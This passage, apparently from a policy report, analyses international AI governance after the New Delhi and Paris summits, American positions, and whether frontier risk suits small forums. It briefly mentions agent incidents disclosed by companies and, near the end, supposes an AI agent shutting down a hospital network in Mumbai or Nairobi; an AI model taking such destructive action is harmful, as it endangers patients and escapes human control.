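Some evidence supports the idea that India pushed frontier risk into other forums. The New Delhi declaration contains no promise on frontier models that governments could follow up. The Paris Call's list of the earlier work it builds on includes the company commitments from Seoul, the Evian meeting and the Security Council session, but not the New Delhi summit.

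France hosted both Paris meetings, and the 2025 summit had already left frontier risk out of its main programme, so India's agenda can hardly be the reason for the later omission. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes discussions of risk in 2025 as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Participants gave talks on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, much as AI Safety Connect did in New Delhi a year later.

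The timing also points to other causes. The main burst of activity came in June and September, after the release of Mythos 5 and the incidents with agents. Even a February summit devoted entirely to safety could not have discussed incidents that companies disclosed in July. But it could have set up a contact group or a way to report incidents, and the New Delhi summit set up neither.

### Would American policy have done the same under any host?

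The United States refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025 and rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi a year later. In the autumn of 2026 it stayed out of both the Finnish-Norwegian appeal and the Paris Call. The American position was much the same each time even though the organisers differed, which is strong evidence that no host could have won American support for a demanding text with broad membership.

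Washington objected to broad international rules but was willing to discuss frontier risk where it had more control. It restricted Anthropic's models, attended the G7 ministers' meeting on AI security, signed a pact with companies at home and opened a dialogue with China.

American policy doesn't fully explain what other governments did. China and India, which often disagree with Washington, also stayed out of the Finnish-Norwegian appeal and the Paris Call. Nine governments signed the Paris Call without the United States. India could have tried something similar in February, with a short declaration for everyone and a stronger text for those willing to sign it. Instead, it sought as many signatures as possible on a single document, which gave the most reluctant governments more influence over the wording.

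### Does the subject suit smaller groups?

Governments have practical reasons to discuss frontier risk in private. A list of unpatched software flaws would be dangerous to share with 90 delegations. Two governments can set up an incident channel between themselves without involving others. At Bletchley, too, governments agreed on testing in a smaller session without China.

But smaller groups did not consistently produce stronger texts, and the participants' willingness seems to have mattered more than their number. In June, the G7 leaders agreed only to further discussion and more information sharing. The BRICS declaration, also from a fairly small group, set no limits on frontier development. In September, about 20 countries called for mandatory testing, and at Bletchley 28 countries, including China, had accepted a warning about catastrophic harm.

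Zeng and colleagues take the opposite view and argue for a safety framework centred on the UN. They say that AI's risks cross borders, that no country can escape them, and that rules in one country or region can't contain them. Their report comes from a programme of the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body, and many contributors work for Chinese institutions and companies. China's government prefers the UN to groups like the G7, so their conclusion is unsurprising. Their argument about borders is still a good one, and the signatories of the Paris Call also described the risks as "inherently global".

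A small group can agree quickly and keep secrets, but it leaves out countries that would suffer from its mistakes. If an AI agent shut down a hospital network in Mumbai or Nairobi, the first to discuss it might be the high-level group that the G7 ministers are considering, which would not include India or Kenya.
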